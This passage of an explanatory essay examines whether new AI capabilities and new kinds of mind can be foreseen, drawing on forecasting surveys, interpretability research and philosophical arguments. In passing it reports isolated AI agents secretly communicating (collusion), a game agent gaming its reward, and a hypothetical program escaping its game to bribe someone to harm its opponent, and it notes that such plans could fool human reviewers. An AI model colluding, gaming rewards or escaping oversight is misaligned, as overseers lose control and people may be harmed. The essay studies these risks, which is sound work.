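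In work presented in 2025, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues explained why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. A model gets a question right if it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability of the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while that of a tempting wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer but still scores zero on the question. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of particular wrong answers too. Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published attempts to predict how models' task scores improve with scale. The results closely followed a simple straight-line law in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

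Forecasters can also use a test's scores from previous years instead of results from small models. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, compares results at the end of 2025 with 421 people's survey predictions from about a year earlier. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. The largest error was on cybersecurity tasks, where forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. The respondents were volunteers who mostly learned of the survey from its organizers' newsletter or social media posts, and they expected faster progress than most people do. Still, their benchmark forecasts were good for one-year predictions in a fast-moving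 field.

All these methods begin with a test, so, like any trend line, they leave out abilities that nobody has thought to test. Early evaluations of language models had this problem. Researchers reused question-and-answer tests from older systems, which learned to give one right answer to each question. They therefore had little reason to check whether a model would do better if it first wrote out its intermediate steps. Models often do, and people noticed this partly by playing with them at length. A forecaster in 2019 could have predicted every score on the existing tests without foreseeing this improvement.

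The dispute about sudden jumps matters less for anticipating new kinds of capability than it may seem to. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right about every disputed case, researchers have better warning of abilities they already measure, but just as many abilities remain unmeasured.

### A workspace that nobody designed

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported finding a structure inside language models that resembles the shared workspace in global workspace theory, a well-known theory of the human mind. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run separately and unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters the workspace, which has limited capacity and from which many other processes can read it.

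Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that does the same job in a language model. They began with one property of the workspace, which is that people can report what is in it. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and at every layer its working state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change to h would affect the model's final state, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts, which gave them a matrix J for each layer. They could then translate any state into a ranking of words:

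lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's table for turning its final state into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging is important because a state might lead to a particular word in one text through a process specific to that text. The effect that remains after averaging is closer to a general tendency to produce that word in suitable contexts.

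When the researchers asked a Claude model to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote out the count. In the middle layers, the method also picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Besides being reportable, these states resembled a workspace in other ways. The model could bring a concept into them when instructed, and it used them for multi-step reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning.

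Researchers had already described the global workspace in brains and seriously considered it for AI. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988, and Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* credits Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with the version that inspired much of the work. In 2021 Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed ways to build a workspace into deep-learning systems. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long checked whether language models already had one and did not find a strong case that they did.

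Surprisingly, ordinary training seems to have produced such a structure without anyone designing it. Gurnee and colleagues write that it was "not obvious" that language models should have one. In the brain, the workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, which have no direct counterpart in the design of these models. But a shared format is useful to any system that has to pass intermediate results between many processes, so the finding was somewhat plausible in advance. It is fair to say that the possibility had been described, but that few people expected it in language models.

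The resemblance is also incomplete. The researchers found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information moves through the layers in one direction. They also could not say whether the competition for space they saw matches the sudden "ignition" by which information is thought to enter the workspace in a brain. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they discussed the work with one of Anthropic's researchers over several rounds in May and June, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the report, but it also means that the best-qualified outside readers helped shape the version they were commenting on.

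The most important limitation for the question of new kinds is that the method can describe a state only with single tokens from the model's vocabulary, although the researchers have extensions for longer words and phrases. If a model used a distinction that has no human word, the method would either show the nearest words or miss it. Most of what the model represents also lies outside the workspace the researchers found. They recognised the workspace because neuroscientists had described what to look for, and nobody had a similar description of whatever may be in the rest.

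In another case from 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another. Earlier work had discussed the general risk of AI systems colluding. Drexler's 2019 report described ways to prevent it in question-answering systems, such as giving them different knowledge and roles, having them criticise one another's proposals, and leaving them no memory of earlier exchanges. In early 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a long survey of the risks from multiple AI agents, which listed collusion as one of three main types of failure. Neither work singled out an episode like this one, with so many agents in a setting meant to keep them apart, but both gave readers a reason to check whether the agents were really isolated. If the people responsible didn't check thoroughly enough, they failed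 to apply a known idea, and a longer list of possibilities would not have helped them.

### Expert forecasts against results

Surveys of forecasters give clearer examples of errors of degree, because every question names a development in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

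| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were clearly too low, and the superforecasters' were lower. But all of them knew that an AI might win a gold medal in mathematics, since they were forecasting it. On the tournament's questions about other subjects, the same people sometimes overestimated progress. For example, they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Across all the questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that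 extended the current trend.

The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake, which became clear sooner. In late 2025 the institute asked experts to forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

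That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, there were only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five of them. When the question was asked, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI systems had already solved. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026, or about two problems out of 15, was still too low, but 15 problems are too few to give strong evidence of how far off it was.

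Mathematics is a better example because the gap between forecast and event is so large. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers who sits on the same panel, compares many such forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Formal validation may take years, but if the solution holds up, the median estimate will have been about 28 years too late. That would still be an error about timing, because mathematicians had imagined machines that prove theorems long before there were language models, and the survey included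 a question about the possibility.

Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls woefully off. He traces some of his other low forecasts to an arithmetic mistake. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like going from 10% to 12%. He also wasn't sure that the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. People can correct such errors, and he says his forecasts improved once he had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its experts and superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026, though raising an estimate doesn't add new developments to the list of those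 being estimated.

Surveys are poor at revealing which kinds of development forecasters failed to imagine, because somebody has to think of a development before writing a question about it. If nobody does, no forecaster loses points for missing it. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed had a smaller version of this problem. Forecasters estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas, including AI's power to persuade people. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that persuasion would go from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework. None of the available answers allowed for that, so the question was never resolved.

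## Is there a proof that new ideas cannot be predicted?

One could blame most of the misses so far on forecasters who searched too narrowly or surveys that didn't ask the right question. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought some misses would remain however good forecasters became. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown by logic alone that nobody can predict the future course of human history.

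### Popper's argument

Historicism was Popper's name for the view that history follows laws, and that anyone who knows those laws can work out what society will become. Marxism was his main example. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument in three steps, which come to this:

1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Rational methods cannot tell us how knowledge will grow.
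3. Rational methods therefore cannot tell us what course history will take.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted conditional predictions about society, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", and thought such predictions typical of science. He held that long-term unconditional predictions, which he called prophecies, are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system fits this description, so astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead. Their success gives us no reason to expect that anyone can predict revolutions, because society is not that kind of system. Popper also warned against confusing trends with laws, because a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

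The physicist David Deutsch draws heavily on Popper but separates prediction from prophecy a little differently in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). For Deutsch, a prediction follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. He remarks that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had not conceived of them. In the case of nuclear energy, this unawareness did not last long. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel after reading about radioactivity, but his bombs went on exploding for days, and the physicist Leo Szilard did not think of the nuclear chain reaction until 1933.

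Critics have attacked Popper's argument on several grounds. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of the book, Herbert Marcuse complained that it is often hard to tell who had ever held the theory Popper was attacking. Peter Urbach questioned the whole case in a 1978 article, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, Lagerspetz (2004) reconstructed the argument and defended it against some of its critics, but concluded that the argument itself depends on a weak form of historicism.

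That charge is understandable. The argument requires knowledge to keep shaping history, and Popper expects it to because it has done so until now. He is projecting a trend into the future to support a general claim about what drives history, but he himself said that trends are not laws. The claim is very probably true. Still, the conclusion does not rest on logic alone, because if people stopped making discoveries, their future knowledge would no longer be an obstacle to predicting history.

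### Can a predictor know its own next result?

Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's short argument that no one can is that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought this reasoning was sound but accepted that it was not a logical proof.

The Mises Wire article objects that the short version is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they are bound to miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

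The short version also does not distinguish between having an idea and knowing that it is true. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet should be if Newton's theory was correct, and Johann Galle then found Neptune there. Astronomers knew that the planet existed only after Galle had looked, but Adams and Le Verrier had already told them what to look for. This suggests that Popper's claim is more plausible for new ideas than for the confirmation of existing ones.

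Popper also published a longer proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To see the main idea, suppose that at noon a computer begins to predict the result it will reach at six o'clock. It could work through its own future steps one at a time, but those steps include making the prediction, so it will have the answer at six at the earliest. Or it could find a shortcut and have the answer by one o'clock, but then it would have reached the result at one and would not be predicting something it would learn only at six. Popper applied the conclusion to groups of predictors too, so a society cannot avoid this limit by dividing up the work.

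The proof limits forecasters less than it first appears to. It doesn't rule out reaching a result early, which a forecaster would welcome. People can also know a great deal about a result before they have it. A mathematician trying to factor a 200-digit number, which a colleague made by multiplying two 100-digit primes, knows what sort of answer to expect and can estimate how long the search will take. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years and took 13, although nobody could have written down the sequence at the start.

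A predictor can foresee somebody else's discovery as well. If a fast computer runs the same program as a slow one, its owner will know what the slow one is going to find, but only because the fast one has found it first. Humanity as a whole has no such outsider to consult. An AI that predicted the full content of our future discoveries would already have made them, and Popper's proof would then apply to the AI's own next discovery. (A person who hears a forecast and deliberately does the opposite creates a different problem, which calls for a diagonal argument.)

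### Predicting the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of the argument about ideas rather than knowledge. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the first person describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. Predicting the invention requires saying what a wheel is, which amounts to inventing it, so it is no longer a future invention. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, though he allowed that historians might explain afterwards how it came about.

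The forecaster in this story could have avoided the problem by predicting that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without specifying a mechanism. But that prediction is rather vague, since a sledge or a tame ox would make it come true.

Other forecasts of this kind are much more precise. The Mises Wire article mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They could say what it would do for its owner, which was enough to start considering how it might affect theatres or newspapers.

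Describing a mechanism also doesn't always amount to inventing the thing. Physicists can explain how a fusion power station would work, but nobody has yet built one that sells electricity. MacIntyre's example of the wheel is persuasive partly because the idea of a wheel is so much of the invention. For many technologies, the idea comes early and most of the difficulty is in making it work, which leaves decades to anticipate them.

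MacIntyre's argument establishes only that nobody can explain how an invention works before somebody has had the idea for it. This doesn't show that any particular idea is beyond what a forecaster could think of. The Stone Age forecaster, for example, got the idea by trying to make a forecast. By definition, nobody today can name an idea that nobody has today, but it would take evidence to show that there are ideas nobody today *could* have.

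Stanford suggests that some theories make sense only to people who already have certain earlier ones, which is a reason to believe that new ideas cannot be predicted. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, makes a similar point about the ancient Romans, who could not predict what electronic computers would do to society because they had never contemplated such machines. Better forecasting methods would not have helped them much, because they lacked too many of the ideas that led to computers.

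Rescher also gives an example of something nobody can know, an idea that will never occur to any human being. We can be fairly sure that such ideas exist, but we can't produce one, because producing it would mean having it. Similarly, forecasters may have good reason to think that the catch-all contains something, but anything they named would move onto the list.

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply to new kinds of mind, which by definition forecasters cannot describe until they have extended their concepts. But whether any such minds are coming is a factual question that logic cannot settle.

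### Can anyone list the uses of an engine block?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reach a related conclusion by considering the affordances of ordinary objects. Affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, are the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry.

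Their main example is the engine block of a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack (the bottles go in the cylinder bores) or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. They call the number of uses indefinite, meaning that nobody can know it or list the uses in advance, but they do not insist that it is infinite. One reason is that the uses do not follow from one another. A paperweight only needs to be heavy, so you cannot infer from the block's use as a paperweight that its corners can crack coconuts. The other reason is that uses depend on goals and circumstances, which keep changing. For example, the block could not have been a wine rack before anyone had bottles of wine to store.

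The claim that nobody can list the uses is too strong if taken literally. Suppose someone printed every English sentence of up to fifty words that begins "Use the engine block to". The list would be finite, and it would include the coconuts, along with any use people will think of in the next century that today's words can express briefly. But it would also include a vast number of false or meaningless sentences, with nothing to mark the good ones. Like the list of every program, it wouldn't help anyone find out what the possibilities are.

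The more modest claim, that nobody can list only the real uses and be sure the list is complete, seems right. Roli and colleagues support it with examples rather than a strict proof, but it is hard to imagine a counterexample. The claim also fits AI well, because what people can do with a language model depends on what they want and what other software they connect it to, and no company can know all of that when it releases the model. The company can still rule out some uses without a complete list, just as we can tell that nobody will use an engine block as a lifeboat without listing everything it could be used for.

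### Could an algorithm find them?

Roli and colleagues argue from the unlistable uses to the much bolder conclusion that no algorithm can achieve true general intelligence. They argue that an algorithm works with a fixed stock of categories and can only deduce things from them. New uses cannot be deduced from known ones, so an algorithm will find a new use only if its designers have already programmed in the necessary facts and rules. They compare it to a child with a huge box of LEGO, who can build an enormous number of things, but only by joining the bricks in the ways they allow, while a person with a knife and some sticky tape is not restricted in this way.

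They extend this to robots, using the example of one that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. The robot might discover through random movements that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not know that this mattered more than being able to push the block to the left. If the solution needs several such steps, the robot cannot tell that it is getting closer.

In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one unimpressed LessWrong reader asks why a system that learns would need a list of uses at all. Another disputes the claim that an AI's actions do not come from the history of its own internal organisation, replying that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.

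The question about learning concerns the weakest step in the argument. Suppose a program has a physics simulation containing an engine block and a coconut, and a score for how much of the shell breaks. The simulation records shape, weight and hardness, but has no entry for "nutcracker". The program tries thousands of blows, keeps the ones that do more damage, and finds that hitting the coconut with a corner of the block works best. The program follows its rules at every step, but nobody had to list this use of the block beforehand or deduce it from the block's use as a paperweight.

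Roli and colleagues anticipate this sort of reply. They say that whatever the program finds was implicit from the beginning, because its designers chose the variables and the score. But if that disqualifies a discovery, it may disqualify human ones too, since a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block is using properties the block already had and a brain that obeys the laws of physics. Exempting people requires assuming that brains do something no algorithm could do, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

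Roli and colleagues say that the coconut robot's journey to the solution would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". Luck sometimes succeeds, so they have argued only that the task would be very slow, which makes it practically impossible at most. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same complaint about a book in which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can perfectly model the human brain. He replies that they show only that this is practically impossible with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

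The best evidence Roli and colleagues offer comes from artificial life, where researchers let simple digital organisms mutate and compete inside a computer. In one such program, Avida, some organisms became predators or parasites, but these simulations always seem to stop growing more complex after a while. Roli and colleagues think this is because the organisms cannot find anything that was not implicit in the original program. But the simulated worlds may equally be too small and simple to reward further complexity, and we cannot tell from the failures which explanation is correct.

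They hold that mathematicians make discoveries through insight, which no algorithmic search can fully capture. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may also count against them. If it holds up, an algorithm will have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, puts more weight on agency. He argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, while algorithms cannot. This may be an important difference, but a system can still find new means to a goal it was given. The 2022 article also allows that algorithms might become powerful systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". The argument is therefore not a good reason to rule out any particular ability in future AI.

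The article also accepts that programs can surprise us. A chess program's moves follow from its rules, but its opponent may be unable to predict those moves. With some programs, the only way to learn the output is to run them. So even if every future AI stayed within a space of possibilities that its designers had fixed, the designers might have no idea what that space contained.

### Naming a job and naming a mechanism

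Turing's 1950 forecast is a good test of these arguments because it specified only a task, passing for a person in typed conversation. Had he also forecast the mechanism, he might have written that a program would turn each piece of text into a list of numbers and let each list draw on the earlier ones according to how relevant they were, and that training would adjust billions of numbers until the program was good at predicting the next piece.

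That roughly describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. If Turing had written it down, he would have had the central idea 67 years early, and on MacIntyre's view he would have been inventing it rather than predicting it. He still could not have built one, because no computer of his time had nearly enough memory. The line between a job and a mechanism is also not always sharp. In the same paper, Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it, which outlines a mechanism but leaves out most of the details.

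His forecast was enough for people to start thinking about machines that impersonate humans, but it gave them no reason to expect the peculiarities of a text predictor. Someone who knew only the job the machine would do could not have worked those out.

In terms of the four grades of anticipation, the arguments have these consequences:

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
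| Popper on self-prediction | Understanding a discovery before anyone has made it | Covering it, describing what it will do, or estimating when it will come |
| MacIntyre on the wheel | Describing a mechanism before anyone has had the idea | Describing the job, or having the idea early |
| Roli and colleagues on unlistable uses | Describing every use in advance and knowing that the list is complete | Describing any particular use |
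| Roli and colleagues on algorithms | Nothing, unless brains do something that no algorithm can | All four grades |

None of the arguments shows that people can't recognise a new thing once it exists. Someone who could never have described a wheel might still see a cart go by and understand at once why wheels are useful.

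## Can a less capable mind foresee what a more capable one could do?

Someone who sees a cart and understands the point of wheels is about as clever as the person who invented them, but a future AI may be far more capable than the people trying to anticipate it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter, in which the editor John Campbell told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

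### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean unpredictability" for the inability to predict the exact choices of an agent that is better than oneself at a task. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*). Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and the better it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

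Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to predictions made without a machine's help, since anyone with a second copy of the chess program could look up its moves. The argument also rules out only complete prediction. A beginner can often guess that a strong player will recapture a queen, but a beginner who guesses nine moves out of ten correctly may still lose because of the tenth.

Your confidence that Deep Blue will beat you at chess is separate from your predictions of its individual moves. Suppose it has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. Those probabilities are well calibrated but not very useful. Suppose another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using whatever probabilities you gave for Deep Blue. You then have the same expectations of both programs on every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely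 is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, your position is probably worse than you had realised, because Deep Blue chose that move over the one you expected.

A forecaster can therefore predict what a stronger agent will achieve without knowing how, much as Turing described what a machine should do without describing its mechanism. But the forecaster has to know what the agent wants, and the situation has to allow skill to determine the outcome. Deep Blue, for example, would lose to a decent club player if it started without its queen and rooks.

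Arbital suggests that people can learn something even about an agent whose goal they don't know. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that somebody had designed it to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. But explorers today could recognise the cables only because physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911. An explorer from 1850 could have noticed that the cables were very cold, but wouldn't have known that the cold let them carry electricity without resistance.

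### Plans that nobody would recognise

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all its options in mind. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a less competent agent can also surprise us by searching among options that people rarely consider. In 2016, for instance, a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. This did not make it a better racer than a human, so an unexpected action is weak evidence that a system is more intelligent than we are.

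Noughts and crosses is the opposite case. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and people can learn to play perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw. But the rules only limit moves on the board, and a machine might act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

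An agent is strongly uncontainable if we would not recognise its plan as workable even after seeing it, because the plan relies on facts we lack. Somebody in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a proposal to run river water through it. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

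They would change their minds if you switched it on, since anyone can feel cold air. Strong uncontainability is therefore a problem for people who must judge a plan before anyone carries it out. A company that reviews an AI's plans and blocks the ones that look dangerous would approve a dangerous plan if its reviewers thought the plan would do nothing.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect much more capable agents to be strongly uncontainable. First, people understand some domains poorly. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and past discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising, so there are probably more to come. Second, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although human brains had not changed, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn about the laws of nature.

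People understand some domains well enough to identify things that no agent could do, however capable. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change atomic nuclei, and lead and gold nuclei have different numbers of protons. So no intelligence can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. There is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because the apparent absence of aliens would be even harder to explain if such travel were possible.

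A limit on what can be done should name the method it rules out. People can rule out a method they understand, but ruling out a result requires knowing something about every method. For example, someone could correctly have told an alchemist that nobody would ever turn lead into gold by chemistry, but not that nobody would ever do it at all. Physicists at CERN have since made minute amounts of gold by sending lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light.

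Some problems also limit every agent equally. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown roughly 240 million times (5¹²), to the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so greater intelligence will not help anyone predict its path much further. A skilled player can succeed despite this limit by using the flippers to keep the ball where it is easy to control.

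### Wolpert's two statistical arguments

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't understand our answers about the world or even form the idea of a question. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert asks whether there are equally basic concepts that human brains can never form. No lesson could teach us such concepts, whereas a person from the eleventh century could have understood an air conditioner after some physics lessons. Wolpert's question also excludes unprovable theorems and the number of cells in a particular dinosaur, because in those cases people can say what they don't know.

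His first statistical argument counts species. Every other species that has ever lived, he says, lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality fully, because there are parts of human science that none of its members could grasp. Only our own case is open. He then applies Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the next case will have a feature when s of the n cases so far have had it:

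P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible frequency of the feature was equally likely before anyone looked, and that the next case is drawn from the same population. If all n species so far are deficient, then s equals n, and the answer depends only on how many species we count.

| Comparison class | Cases, all deficient | Probability that humans are deficient too |
|---|---|---|
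| A billion other species | 1,000,000,000 | 99.9999999% |
| The other living great apes | 7 | 89% |
| Other species that have developed science | 0 | 50% |

Wolpert calls the argument crude. Its main weakness is the choice of comparison class. No other species can do algebra either, so applying the rule to a billion species would make it practically certain that humans can't. The rule fails there because humans differ from other species in a way that matters for algebra, and the same difference matters for understanding physics. Wolpert also finds the other species deficient by comparing them with human science, which already makes humans the exception. The last row avoids this problem, but it has no cases, so its 50% is just the rule's starting assumption.

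The second argument concerns kinds of ability, such as sensing the outside world, remembering past events and planning. Wolpert argues that the full set of these kinds found among Earth's organisms has grown over evolutionary history, and has never shrunk except during mass extinctions. If it continues to grow, future organisms will have kinds of ability that no living species, including ours, has.

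We can't easily check whether the collection of kinds of mind has ever shrunk, because an extinct animal's way of thinking leaves few traces. We would probably miss a lost ability that no living species shares. Still, new kinds of ability may plausibly appear, particularly now that engineers are building minds too. People may be able to understand these abilities without having them. For example, biologists have worked out how bats find their way by echoes, although humans can't do it as bats do.

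Wolpert's other evidence is the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, which is also the form of human speech. He suspects that mathematics takes this form because of how people talk rather than how the world is. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also feel lucky that scent trails were all it needed. But the comparison may understate what strings of symbols can do, since they can encode pictures, music and the ant's scent trails too. The philosopher Colin McGinn and David Deutsch disagree mainly about how far people can get with such strings.

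### Can people understand anything that has an explanation?

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Different species perceive different properties of the world and none perceives them all, so he sees no reason to expect that any species can understand everything. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not.

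His example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks some property of the brain explains it in an entirely natural way. But he argues that we can't find that property by introspecting, which shows us consciousness but not the brain, or by examining a brain, where we see only cells. Nor can we infer it from what we see in the brain, because such inferences lead only to more physical properties of the same sort. He concludes that humans cannot form the concept that would connect the brain and consciousness.

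However, physicists have often moved beyond what they could perceive. Nobody sees curved spacetime, but people developed the concept and use it to correct satellite clocks. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis fits badly with intellectual history, and notes that McGinn himself acknowledges that it is an intuition rather than an argument.

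In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry object that McGinn confuses being unable to find an explanation intuitively satisfying with being unable to state it correctly. Physicists, for example, calculate very successfully with quantum mechanics while disagreeing about what it means. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* replies that access to a theory requires an inner grasp of it as well as the ability to represent it. On the question of anticipation, McGinn may be right that people could not understand the answer, even if he is wrong that they could not describe it.

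Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that people can understand anything that can be understood. He reasons from the fact that a universal computer can run any program another computer can run, given enough time and memory. If brains are universal in this way, a more advanced mind might be faster than ours or remember more, but people could make up the difference with notebooks and machines. He compares the belief in things beyond all human understanding to belief in the supernatural, because both put part of the world beyond explanation.

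A person can carry out a computation without understanding it, as the man in Searle's Chinese room does. Suppose you worked through GPT-3 with pencil and paper. It has 175 billion parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce a token. At one operation per second, without sleep, the first token would take you about 11,000 years. You would have followed every step and still have no idea why the model produced that token, or what it would have produced if the question had been slightly different.

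A person can get the right answer without seeing why it is right. For example, someone can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and get 5,050. Someone else might notice that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The second person can explain the answer and find the sum up to 1,000 almost immediately, while the first has to go back to adding.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram builds much of his account of minds on such shortcuts. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he argues that for many systems the only general way to find out what they will do is to run their rules step by step. Brains cope because even these systems have some regularities, and a concept like "rock" lets us use a regularity without tracking every detail. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, but an artificial neural network can easily contain millions of clusters of activity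 that might count as concepts, most of which have no name in any language. Wolfram leaves open how many of these clusters are useful ideas and how many are just by-products of compressing the data.

A mind that could hold more concepts at once might use a shortcut too large for a human to take in. Deutsch could answer that people would divide it into parts, write those down and share the work. About a hundred mathematicians did this to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra whose proof fills many thousands of pages. But Deutsch's argument from the universality of computers guarantees only that people can carry out the steps, not that every explanation divides into parts they can grasp and put back together. Wolfram is cautiously optimistic. He says one might expect us to understand minds beyond ours about as well as a cat understands algebra, but he thinks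 the general theory of computation gives us a better chance than the cat.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

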